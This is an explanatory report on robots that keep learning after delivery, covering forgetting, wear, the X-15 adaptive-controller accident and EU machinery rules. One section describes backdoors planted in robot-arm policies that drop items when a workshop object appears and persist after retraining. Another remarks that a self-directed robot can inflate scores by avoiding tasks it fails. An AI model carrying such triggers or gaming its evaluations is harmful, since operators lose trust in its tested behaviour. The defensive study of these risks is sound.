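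Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had better results on a real KUKA arm. They trained a policy in simulation, varying the stiffness and damping of the joints widely, then let it keep learning on the arm. The arm had to reach four targets, one after another, without rotating a joint too far, and made 100 attempts of up to ten seconds at each target. The team tested the same forgetting penalty with and without a second objective that reduced the safety cost.

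With the forgetting penalty alone, the arm reached a little further towards its targets but kept overshooting and hitting its joint limits. With the safety objective alone, it stayed within the allowed average cost but got worse at reaching the targets it wasn't practising. Only the combination improved on the original policy across all four targets, but the arm adapted more slowly because the penalty held back useful changes as well as harmful ones.

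In a harder task, the arm had to line up its gripper with a box and grasp it. After 100 practice attempts, the real arm's success rate rose from 20% to 60%, and the measured safety cost fell to zero. The team reports results over five runs, and every success rate is a multiple of 20%, so the improvement may be from one successful grasp to three.

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the forgetting penalty alone failed to keep the robot safe, and adding an explicit safety objective made the robot safer. The arm faced a much easier change than the simulated runners did. Its designers had already trained it for joints of widely varying stiffness, whereas the runners lost whole legs. Josifovski and colleagues assume that any change on the real robot stays within the range covered in training, and their system can't detect when it doesn't. That range might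 include a stiff knee on the mine robot but not a cracked one.

Both studies also limit only average safety costs. The KUKA arm's software stopped an attempt when a joint reached its limit. In the grasping task, the team set these limits 10 degrees short of the mechanical ones, so a violation ended the attempt without destroying a motor. A robot that slips on a steel plate has no equivalent margin unless its designers build one into a safety filter, and the filter's guarantee holds only while its assumptions are true.

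### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also keep its old skills but get worse at learning new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues showed that networks trained by standard methods on a long series of tasks gradually learned less from each, until they did no better than a shallow network. They addressed this by continually resetting a small number of little-used units to random values, so that part of the network is always able to learn. Coursey and colleagues cite several later attempts to reduce the problem in reinforcement learning, but focus on forgetting in their own experiments.

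Protection against forgetting can add to the difficulty. Elastic weight consolidation, as Coursey and colleagues use it, adds a new penalty term after every task. If a weight was equally important in ten earlier tasks, the ten terms together pull it towards the average of its old values ten times as strongly as one term would. After enough seasons underground, the mine robot might have few weights left that it could change without a large penalty. Lowering λ would make the weights easier to change, but the robot would forget more.

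This failure is easy to miss on an isolated robot because the robot performs well as long as nothing changes. Its reduced ability to learn shows only when conditions change, for example when it takes three weeks to adjust to a new floor instead of the three days it would once have needed.

### A body that wears

Some forgetting is useful. A gait that suited the mine robot's knee on delivery may no longer suit it two years later, and the robot should then replace that gait. Nguyen and colleagues treat the robot's model of its own body as something that must change over its lifetime, along with its policy, perception, memory and planning.

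An outdated body model can also make other safeguards ineffective. If a robot with a damaged knee tests a new gait in a simulation that still has a healthy one, the gait may pass the test and then make the real robot fall. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that found self-updating software agents can become less safe through changes to their models, memories, tools and workflows. They add a fifth source of risk, the body, which software agents don't have.

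As a partial remedy, they suggest tying the size of each update to how uncertain the robot's predictions are. After a technician replaces a gripper, for example, the robot would at first make only small changes to how it grasps, then larger ones as it gained experience with the new part. This works best when the robot detects or is told of a change, but no one reports gradual wear, such as a knee losing another half per cent of its stiffness. The mine robot could check for such wear at its dock by moving each joint through a fixed pattern and comparing the motor currents with those recorded on delivery.

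A one-day test can't show whether a robot copes with wear, so the survey proposes four measures that cover the robot's whole lifetime. Suppose the mine robot photographs ten gauges per shift until a knee suddenly loosens, then averages 6, 8, 9 and 10 per shift over the next four update periods.

| Measure | Definition | Mine robot |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate | 1 ÷ (update periods until performance is back near its old level) | 1/3 |
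| Transient cost | total performance lost until then | 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7 gauges |
| Forgetting rate | average, over all mastered skills, of best past level minus present level | depends on its other skills |
| Safety-regression rate | share of update periods in which the robot broke its safety requirements | depends on its safety record |

The first two measures count time from a definite event, so they suit a broken part better than slow wear. If the knee loosens over a year, there is no obvious day to start counting from. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that slow recovery may reflect a change that is hard to adapt to rather than a poor learner, and that a robot that chooses its own tasks can score well by avoiding the ones it fails.

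The forgetting rate can hide the most serious losses because it is an average. If a robot has 20 skills and its success at recovering from a stumble drops from 90% to 10%, the forgetting rate is only 0.04, provided the other 19 skills are unchanged. The robot's average score may still rise because it has learned to walk faster.

Nguyen and colleagues identify two safety gaps in their survey. First, they know of no humanoid system that explicitly stops an update from weakening a safety-critical skill. They propose a protected list of such skills, and the robot would reject any update that made one of them worse. Second, existing safeguards largely overlook changes to the body model. They also find no accepted benchmark that tests whether a humanoid can improve while both its surroundings and its body change, so nobody can yet say how well current systems would do on the four measures.

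A robot with a worn knee may be unable to recover from a stumble as well as it once did, whatever policy it uses. A rule that forbids any loss of this ability would then block every update, including one that makes the best of the damaged joint. The designers would have to compare each new policy with the old one on the robot's current body, and set a separate minimum level of performance below which the robot stops working and waits for repair.

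### Planted experience and hidden triggers

The failures so far need no enemy. Somebody might also interfere with what a robot learns, before delivery or afterwards.

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies tampering before a robot is delivered. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained model do what an attacker wants when a particular cue appears, while the model otherwise behaves normally. Developers can unknowingly acquire one if they train on someone else's demonstrations or start from someone else's model.

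In one experiment, researchers planted backdoors in policies for two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, which sorted screws or packed items into a tray. The trigger was an ordinary-looking workshop object. When it was absent, the arms completed 37 of 40 runs. When it was in view, they performed the wrong action, such as dropping an item, in 36 of 40. These policies would have passed an acceptance test that didn't include the object. A safety filter wouldn't have helped either, because dropping a screw doesn't break any limit on speed, force or position.

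Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies on the sorting task, with five runs for each version. After further training on clean data, the backdoor still took effect in three or four of the five runs, and the arm never completed its task while the cue was present. The second remedy, a program that found suspicious background objects and removed them from the camera image, let the arm complete all five runs. The paper also counts one run in which the backdoor took effect, so the two figures may come from separate tests. On a Jetson AGX Orin, the type of computer CogRun used, the arm completed 29 work cycles in ten minutes with this program and 32 without it.

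This was a small preliminary study, and the program assumes that the cue is in the background rather than on the object the arm is handling. But the retraining result suggests that a robot learning alone might keep a backdoor through months of ordinary practice, since nothing would correct its response to a cue that never appears.

After delivery, an attacker could also teach the robot that a dangerous action is safe by altering its stored records or repeatedly staging misleading situations. Zhang and colleagues tested only altered training demonstrations, so their results don't show how well either method would work. The check that Opryshko and colleagues developed might reject some planted records, because it evaluates what the robot would learn from each one. But it would accept a record whose reward looked normal, and it needs trustworthy data to start from. Signing each record when the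 robot creates it would expose later tampering, but not staged situations.

Keeping a robot offline blocks remote attacks, including false updates and attacks copied to many robots at once. It does not protect against a backdoor that was already in the model on delivery, because the cue that triggers the backdoor reaches the robot through its camera.

Isolation also delays repairs. If the manufacturer discovers a backdoor in March and a technician visits the mine in September, the robot runs with the backdoor for six months and nobody sees its odd behaviour. The manufacturer could send signed updates on a memory card, as the law may require for security fixes, but then the card reader must also be protected from attackers.

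A robot behind a locked gate is probably safer without a network connection, since an attacker has to get close to it and can reach only one robot at a time. This advantage is weaker if strangers can walk up to the robot, or if its developers can't trace where its model and training data came from. In those cases, the developers need to check the robot more thoroughly before delivery and keep a copy of its original policy in memory that the learning software can't change. The robot could use that copy to undo harmful lessons it learned after delivery, but not to remove a backdoor that was already in the original policy.

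## Systems in service and the X-15 accident

Machines that correct themselves from experience have worked in factories, cars and aircraft for decades. In nearly all of them, the designers pick a few numbers that the machine may adjust, and everything else in the controller stays fixed. A robot that practises by trial and error and changes a whole neural network, as CogRun does, learns in a far more open-ended way, and there are almost no public records of how such robots have performed in service.

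### Correcting a motion that repeats

A factory arm may make the same weld thousands of times a day. If it swings 4 mm wide at the same corner every time, it can use the error from one cycle to correct the next. Engineers call this iterative learning control. The simplest version is

u(k+1) = u(k) + L × e(k)

where u(k) is the correction added to the command in cycle k, e(k) is the error measured in that cycle, and L is a learning gain that the designers choose. In practice the controller stores a separate correction for each moment of the motion and applies the rule to all of them.

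Whether the error shrinks depends on how strongly the arm responds. If each millimetre of correction moves the tool by g millimetres, the error in the next cycle is

e(k+1) = (1 − g × L) × e(k)

With L at 0.5, the same rule can work well or badly:

| Cycle | Error if g = 1 | Error if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 mm | 4 mm |
| 1 | 2 mm | −6 mm |
| 2 | 1 mm | 9 mm |
| 3 | 0.5 mm | −13.5 mm |

When g is 1, the error halves each cycle. When g is 5, the controller overcorrects, so the error changes sign and grows by half each cycle. The error shrinks for any g between 0 and 4, so designers need only a rough idea of how the arm responds. But a flexible arm responds much more strongly to corrections near the frequency at which it naturally vibrates, so designers usually filter out the fast part of the error before the controller learns from it.

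A cap on the correction makes a wrong guess less dangerous. If the controller may add at most 1 mm in either direction and g is 5, the errors run 4, −1, 1.5, −1, 1.5 and so on. The errors stop growing but never settle. This is called a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a fixed size.

FANUC, a Japanese robot manufacturer, sells a product called Learning Vibration Control that needs no cloud service. An accelerometer on the tool measures how the arm shakes while it repeats its program, and the controller learns a correction that lets the arm move faster without shaking. The operator can then remove the sensor, after which the arm replays the stored correction but no longer learns.

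The mine robot could use iterative learning to lift a gauge cover if it stood in nearly the same spot each time. The method would work much less well for walking, because loose gravel moves between trips, so the errors on one trip are a poor predictor of the errors on the next.

### Corrections with a limit and an alarm

Petrol engines have long used a bounded form of learning. The engine's computer looks up in a table how much fuel to inject, then checks the result with an oxygen sensor in the exhaust. If the mixture repeatedly has too little fuel, the computer raises a correction called the long-term fuel trim, which it keeps for later trips. With a trim of +8%, the engine injects 8% more fuel than the table specifies.

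The manufacturer caps the trim, often at around 25%. If an air leak or a blocked injector requires a larger correction, the trim stops at the cap and the car turns on a warning light. California's engine diagnostics rules require cars to report a fault when the correction reaches the manufacturer's limit.

The warning is as important as the cap, because a controller that compensates for a fault also hides it. The designers of the mine robot could limit how far its gait may shift to spare the worn knee, and keep the robot at its dock once it reaches that limit. Otherwise the robot might walk normally until the knee was about to fail.

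The European Space Agency tried a different kind of on-board learning on OPS-SAT, a shoebox-sized satellite that orbited from 2019 to 2024 as a test bed for new software. In one experiment, the satellite's computer trained small classifiers in orbit to recognise from light-sensor readings when direct sunlight put the camera at risk. The classifiers did not steer the satellite. ESA also kept the experiments separate from the conventional computer that kept the satellite running, and ground controllers could stop an experiment and recover from a software failure.

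OPS-SAT shows that a small, remote computer can train a simple model on its own data. The satellite still depended on people on the ground, who chose the experiment, uploaded the software and read the results when it passed over a ground station.

### A neural network on a fighter

In 2006 NASA let a neural network adjust the flight controls of a piloted, heavily modified F-15 fighter during flight. The network changed the controller's gains based on measurements of how the aircraft responded. The aim was to keep the aircraft flyable after damage.

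The engineers simulated the damage through the control software. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes tests in which the software held one stabilator, a movable tail surface, in a fixed position. Pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the neural network. Other flights simulated a sudden loss of stability.

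With the frozen stabilator, the network's adaptation generally improved the pitch response but made the aircraft harder to fly, because the pilots tended to set off a rolling oscillation as they tried to correct its motion. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe later work to improve the adaptive controller.

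Most of the protection came from outside the network. NASA tested the software on the ground, then planned the flights for a limited range of conditions. Slides by Bosworth list a conventional flight control mode, programmed by Boeing, alongside the research mode. If an experiment went badly, the pilot could return to the conventional mode and to an undamaged aircraft. The mine robot could also fall back on a conventional controller, but that wouldn't repair a cracked knee.

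### Searching for the edge of stability

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber carried it to about 14 km and released it, and it could then climb above 100 km. At that height its tail surfaces had almost no air to push against. On the way down they quickly became more effective as the air thickened, so a controller gain that suited one part of the flight was badly wrong for another.

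Two of the three X-15s had controllers whose gains the pilot selected. The third, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised each gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability and began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Unlike the controller in Rohrs's simulated counterexample, whose gain drifted past the stability limit undetected, the MH-96 was designed to find that limit, because the highest usable gain made the aircraft follow the pilot's commands most closely.

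The controller also used its gains to determine when to fire small thrusters. A very high gain meant the tail surfaces were having little effect, so the aircraft was probably in thin air and needed the thrusters.

This worked well for most of the MH-96's 65 flights. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain controllers in thick air and clearly better in thin air and during re-entry. It also worked when the aircraft was changed. Engineers once coated one side of the tail with about a centimetre of experimental material, and the handling stayed the same.

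The X-15's adaptive control system worked so well despite failed parts that people often didn't notice the failures. NASA counted ten electronic component failures during the programme. Only two affected performance in flight, and the pilot noticed only one of those. Maintenance technicians found the other eight on the ground. The designers had duplicated most of the electronics, and if one channel failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. This could also mask faults in an isolated robot, which would have no technician to find them.

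NASA also knew of several weaknesses. Most of the time the gain was not at its ideal value, though this usually had no consequences. Electrical noise, turbulence and vigorous use of the stick could all produce signals that the controller treated as oscillation, so it lowered the gain when the pilot might most need it to be high. On one flight, noise degraded the controller so badly that the pilot operated the thrusters by hand.

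The gain could also go too high. Slack in the mechanical linkage hid small oscillations, and large, slow signals could overload the electronics and mask the faster ones the controller was meant to detect. The tail surfaces could turn no faster than 26 degrees per second, so a 10-degree movement commanded over a fifth of a second took nearly two fifths. A correction that late can push the aircraft further the wrong way, which makes the controller command an even larger correction.

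The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll. When pitch control took up all their available movement, none was left for roll. This caused the pilot to lose roll control briefly on two flights.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was making his seventh X-15 flight. The aircraft carried several experiments, including a moving probe on its right wingtip that nobody had used on a high-altitude flight before. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a NASA reanalysis by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives this sequence of events.

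| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | X-15-3 drops from the B-52 and starts to climb |
| 10:31:07 | The probe's motor begins arcing and disturbs the electrical system for 2 minutes 46 seconds |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight instruments and their computer |
| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, which goes too far, and the nose starts to drift right |
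| 10:32:28 | He reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to direct control of the thrusters |
| 10:33:25 | The flight controller tells him he is in "real good shape" |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 goes into a limit cycle |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

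The arcing made Adams's thrusters work only intermittently during the wing-rocking manoeuvre and affected the information he had about the controls. Barshi and colleagues conclude that he had no reliable control until the disturbance ended and that he very likely couldn't recognise the problem.

Adams's main attitude instrument had a normal mode and a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. He had selected the precision mode, which changed the meaning of one of the pointers. When he later took direct control of the thrusters, his responses fitted the normal mode, so he may have misread that pointer.

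According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, a biography of the pilot, the nose was 15 degrees off course at the peak of the flight, about 81 km up. Within half a minute the aircraft was descending with its nose at right angles to its path, and at about 70 km it went into a spin while travelling at five times the speed of sound. The control room had no display of heading, so the flight controller reassured Adams 36 seconds before he reported the spin. Engineers had no recommended way to recover an X-15 from a spin.

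The aircraft nevertheless came out of the spin at about 36 km, through some combination of Adams's flying and its own stability. According to NASA's biography of him, he still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. But the air was thickening rapidly, and the limit cycle prevented the MH-96 from lowering its pitch gain as it needed to. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through their full range at maximum speed, and the aircraft pitched more and more violently. It broke up at around 20 km after loads exceeded 15 g, killing Adams.

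### More than one cause

The joint NASA and Air Force accident board blamed several factors, including the adaptive controller. According to the summary of its findings in NASA's biography, Adams let the aircraft drift off course because he was distracted, misread his instruments and possibly had vertigo. The electrical disturbance weakened the controls and added to his workload. The MH-96 then caused the break-up.

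Later accounts put less of the blame on Adams. The biography describes his cockpit instruments as accurate, but a history published by NASA (2015) reports that the electrical trouble made the inertial flight instruments unreliable and may have disoriented him. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They identify the immediate cause as the combined failure of the aircraft's design and the ground controllers to alert him to possible control problems and false data. They trace this to a management decision not to require environmental tests of experimental equipment before it was installed on the aircraft. In their view, the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the ground controllers had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear.

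The MH-96 still contributed heavily to the outcome. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to loads from the controller's oscillation, and they list its tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a known problem. The controller was also vulnerable to the disturbance earlier in the flight. But the limit cycle probably would not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. The evidence suggests he forgot while under an extremely high workload.

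The pilot of X-15-3 could switch off the adaptive controller, but doing so was one more task when he was already overloaded. The designers could have made the controller disengage automatically when the pilot selected manual control, as the Simplex design cuts off the learned policy when the backup takes over.

The ground team didn't make up for this, although they had a radio link and a stream of data. The data turned erratic at 10:31:07, and one member of the team noticed and reported a control problem during the wing-rocking manoeuvre, but nobody stopped the flight. After the accident, NASA added a display of the aircraft's heading to the control room. A network connection to the mine robot would help only if its supervisors could see the quantities that mattered and knew when to intervene.

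### Replaying the accident in simulation

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, examined how the controller and the aircraft might together have caused the crash, and whether a modern adaptive controller would have done better. Their 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describes an earlier version of the study in detail. They simulated an X-15 with a reconstruction of the MH-96 on a typical high-altitude flight, and after 80 seconds reduced the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80%.

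The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, stayed about 15 degrees off for a while, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive. The adaptive gain also went into a limit cycle. With the same fault, the modern controller recovered and completed the flight. Its stability proof included the limits on how far the tail surfaces could move, and the controller did not adapt to the part of the error that those limits caused. It therefore didn't keep raising its gains to correct an error that the surfaces couldn't remove.

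The match with the real flight is suggestive, but the 80% loss was an assumption. Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the events in 2008 from the radio transcript, without recorded flight data. In the real aircraft, the arcing put noise into the whole electrical system, and NASA's account does not show that it disabled one side of the tail. The simulation also failed to reproduce two events. Its wing-rocking stayed within normal limits, and the simulated aircraft never came out of the spin, whereas the real one recovered before the destructive oscillation began.

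The simulated pilot was a simple formula that steered towards the planned speed and altitude, so the study couldn't test whether a misread instrument or a forgotten switch mattered. The actuator model in the 2008 paper limits how far the tail surfaces can move but not how fast, although NASA treats the limit on the surfaces' speed as central to the instability. Dydek and colleagues claimed in that paper that a modern controller would have completed all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely. Their simulation supports a much narrower claim, that one modern controller survives one assumed fault that the old controller doesn't.

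Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. There were few such vehicles, though, so this is less reassuring than it may seem.

### Robot models that run locally

Current commercial robots with large neural networks mostly avoid the X-15's problem because their controllers don't change in use. One example is Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements and runs on the robot without a data network.

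*Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) introduced the first version of the model in June 2025. Developers can adapt it to a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations. After this adaptation, it averaged about 68% success on seven tasks, such as zipping a lunch box and pouring salad dressing, according to Google's chart. Google's larger model reached 80%, and the best earlier on-device model about 53%.

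On-Device 2 followed in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), compares the two versions on robots that neither had encountered before this extra training. The table gives success rates at the smallest and largest amounts of training data.

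| Robot | On-Device (2025) | On-Device 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

Google doesn't give the number of trials. The percentages could come from as few as 15 trials per figure for the SO101 and 45 for the Dexmate, so the exact values are uncertain, but the improvement between versions is large. Even so, a robot that succeeds 75.6% of the time would fail at two or three of the ten gauge covers on an average trip through the mine.

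In both cases, people supply the examples and developers adapt the model before the robot does its job. Google's announcements and model card do not describe the robot updating its own weights based on its successes and failures in service. "Adapts quickly" here means developers need little data to retrain the model.

A robot that works offline may lose part of the recommended protection. Google DeepMind advises developers to combine On-Device 2 with a separate reasoning model that judges whether an action makes sense, low-level controllers that prevent collisions and control force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The controllers and hardware mechanisms can run on the robot, but Google offers its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through online platforms, so an isolated robot would need a local substitute. Google also evaluated On-Device 2 mainly on stationary two-armed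 robots, and the model card excludes the risks of mobile robots from that evaluation, so an arm on a walking robot in a tunnel would need its own tests.

### What a service record can hide

A long run without accidents can amount to very little experience. An average X-15 flight lasted about 12 minutes after release, so the MH-96's 65 flights add up to roughly 13 hours. The system had flown 64 times without losing an aircraft before its last flight. If flights were independent and equally risky, that record would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate as high as one flight in 22.

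The accident does not show that the MH-96 adaptive controller was more dangerous than the fixed-gain ones. X-15-3, which carried the MH-96, made 65 of the three X-15s' 199 flights. If one fatal accident had been equally likely on any flight, the chance of it happening on X-15-3 would have been about one in three. The case against the MH-96 rests on what investigators learned about how it failed, which is much more useful to designers than the accident count.

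Reliability figures can leave out this kind of failure. NASA's models predicted that the MH-96 would average 200 hours between failures, twice as long as the fixed-gain system, but these predictions covered only component failures. In the final dive, the harm came from the interaction between the gain adjustment, the tail surfaces and the aircraft's speed.

Even less public information exists about learning robots. Companies choose which demonstrations and success rates to publish, and a manufacturer that finds a bad update at a customer's site may fix it without telling anyone else. Accident reports seldom record whether a robot's controller was changing at the time. Nobody can calculate an accident rate, because there is no count of accidents or of the hours robots spend learning in service. Operators of connected fleets could at least collect these figures over the network, but an isolated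 robot's operator gets no data until someone visits the robot.

The long record of narrow adaptation doesn't fill this gap. A fuel trim is one number with a known effect and a fixed cap, so its behaviour in millions of cars is poor evidence of how a neural network like CogRun's will behave.

The X-15 investigators had telemetry, a radio transcript and a cockpit film, which a search party found two weeks after the crash. Investigators of a learning robot would also need the weights it was using when it failed. A robot that updates its weights every day may have overwritten them before anyone reaches it, unless its designers made it keep a copy of every version it used.

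## Safety rules and human oversight of machines that change after delivery

Because there are so few service records, a company that wants to sell a learning robot mainly has to satisfy safety rules. The rules are good evidence of what an assessor will accept but much weaker evidence of what is safe, because nobody has compared accident rates between learning robots that meet them and those that don't.

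### What European machinery law asks for

If the mine were in the EU, the robot would have to comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. In CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), industry groups asked for more time on those provisions, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 did not change the date.

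The regulation has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", alongside general ones for all control systems.

| Requirement | What it means for the mine robot |
|---|---|
| The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | Designers must define the permitted tunnels, movements and jobs before delivery |
| Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must last a year | The robot needs a record of each time the backup controller took over, and why |
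| People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe | Someone needs a way to reach the robot, or it needs a way to come to them |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during learning, if the change could create a hazard | Learning is acceptable only where the designers can show that its results stay harmless |

The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover any hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, from the ways the machine is meant to change. Foreseeing these hazards is manageable for a robot that adjusts its step height but much harder for one that changes a whole neural network.

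A rule about supervision may be the biggest legal obstacle for an isolated robot. It requires an autonomous mobile machine to have, "where relevant", a function that lets a supervisor receive information from it remotely and stop it. The machine must not be able to operate while this function is inactive. A manufacturer could argue that remote supervision isn't relevant in a gated tunnel with nobody inside, but if an assessor disagreed, the mine robot couldn't legally work beyond radio range.

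### When an outsider has to assess the machine

The European Union's regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour only if they perform a safety function, such as stopping before a collision. In the preamble, the European Union justifies this by citing the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data, and a robot without a network connection still has all of these except connectivity.

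The assessment covers only the safety system. A robot whose safety filter learns would therefore need it, but a robot like CogRun, whose fixed backup program handles emergencies, might not. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the safety functions, which also makes technical sense. But it is unclear whether a policy that keeps a heavy robot upright next to a person counts as a safety function.

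Freezing a network may not settle how the regulation applies either. The preamble exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed functions. A frozen network no longer learns, but nobody programmed its behaviour line by line. Intertek (2025), a testing company, interprets the regulation as depending on a system's capabilities, not only on when it learns. Testing companies stand to gain from a broad interpretation, but this one may still be correct.

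The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation, but it won't be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, four chapters were available by 11 November 2026, ten weeks before the regulation applies. The drafts on AI safety functions had not been fully approved, and the editors were still finishing the notes on autonomous mobile machines.

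### The AI Act and the 2026 amendment

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, deals with continued learning in two places. One is Article 15(4), which requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. For example, if the mine robot wrongly learns that the left side of the tunnel is slippery, it stops walking there and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

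Article 43(4) normally requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. Changes made by continued learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Neither article now applies directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the group of articles that includes Article 15, along with the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

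Article 43 isn't on that list, but the Machinery Regulation has a similar rule. A change counts as a substantial modification only if it makes the machine more dangerous, requires new protective measures, and is one the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan. Under either law, a manufacturer benefits from specifying in advance what the robot may learn.

For other products, the main high-risk requirements, including Article 15, apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendment didn't postpone Article 43, but it has little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

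Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the gap this leaves until 2028. It describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to brake for a colleague and keeps no record of why. The criticism is partly right, because the Machinery Regulation does not yet have an equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data and quality management. However, the Regulation requires records of safety decisions from January 2027, at least if the braking system counts as self-evolving.

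### How other regulators handle change

Aviation guidance mostly assumes that a model does not change in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and fix at approval, and leaves learning in operation for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* also distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in service. Under the 2026 amendment, new EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

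Medical-device makers can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the agency asks them to describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. The plan can include updates that a device makes automatically. A similar plan for the mine robot might let it vary its step height between 4 and 8 centimetres and require a set number of test walks before it adopts a new value.

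The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, makes the requirements for safety functions more detailed and adds requirements for cybersecurity. It has no dedicated procedure for approving a policy that keeps changing. The standard is written for robot arms and the workplaces around them, so it would help more with the arm on the mine robot's back than with the robot's legs.

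The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies even to robots that are seldom online, because it covers products whose foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. Connecting to a technician's laptop is enough. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. They must normally provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. The Act calls for automatic updates only where applicable and doesn't require a permanent connection, so a technician could install signed updates from a memory card. The technician should then repeat the robot's safety tests, because a security update can change how quickly the software runs.

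### Whether to freeze the policy

If the mine robot's knee loosens in March and the next technician comes in September, the robot could keep using its approved policy until outsiders have tested a new one, or it could adapt on its own within limits.

One argument for freezing a robot's policy is that a test result describes only the policy that was tested. If the robot changes its weights the next night, nobody knows how much of the result still holds. The robot's own checks are a poor substitute for outside testing, because its judge of success may reward the wrong behaviour and an update gate with 25 trials can easily miss a real decline. Mistakes may also be permanent. Zhou and colleagues include harm to people who share the robot's workspace among the irreversible outcomes. A frozen policy also makes a failure easier to reproduce, so investigators can find its cause.

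Supporters of learning on the machine can reply that the risk can change even when the policy is frozen. The testers approved the mine robot's gait on a healthy knee. By April the robot is using the same gait on a knee whose condition nobody has tested, and shorter steps might prevent a fall.

A supporter of freezing would answer that a damaged robot should stop rather than experiment, because that is when its sensors and predictions deserve the least trust. Designers can also write and test a rule in advance that slows the robot when a knee loosens, so that response doesn't require open-ended learning.

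But stopping can also be harmful. If nobody checks the pumps until September, the mine may flood, and a robot that stops in the wrong place can block an escape route. The robot must also detect that it has left the tested conditions, which is difficult when a joint wears slowly.

The two positions differ much less if the robot may choose only among settings that outsiders have already tested. Five step heights and five speeds give 25 combinations. Testers could try each with a healthy knee and with one they had deliberately loosened, for a total of 50 conditions. The robot could then adapt in April using only gaits that had been tested. Untested floors and faults would remain a risk, and if none of the 25 combinations worked, the robot should wait at its dock.

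Changing a whole network is harder to defend. Nguyen and colleagues' formula for a robot's lifetime performance includes a penalty for changing the body or policy faster than anyone can verify the changes. If a technician's visit every six months is the only outside verification, that penalty favours few, small updates. The robot could still train a new network in the background and leave it switched off until the technician tests it. This is safer but slower, because the new network can't learn from its own mistakes until it controls the robot.

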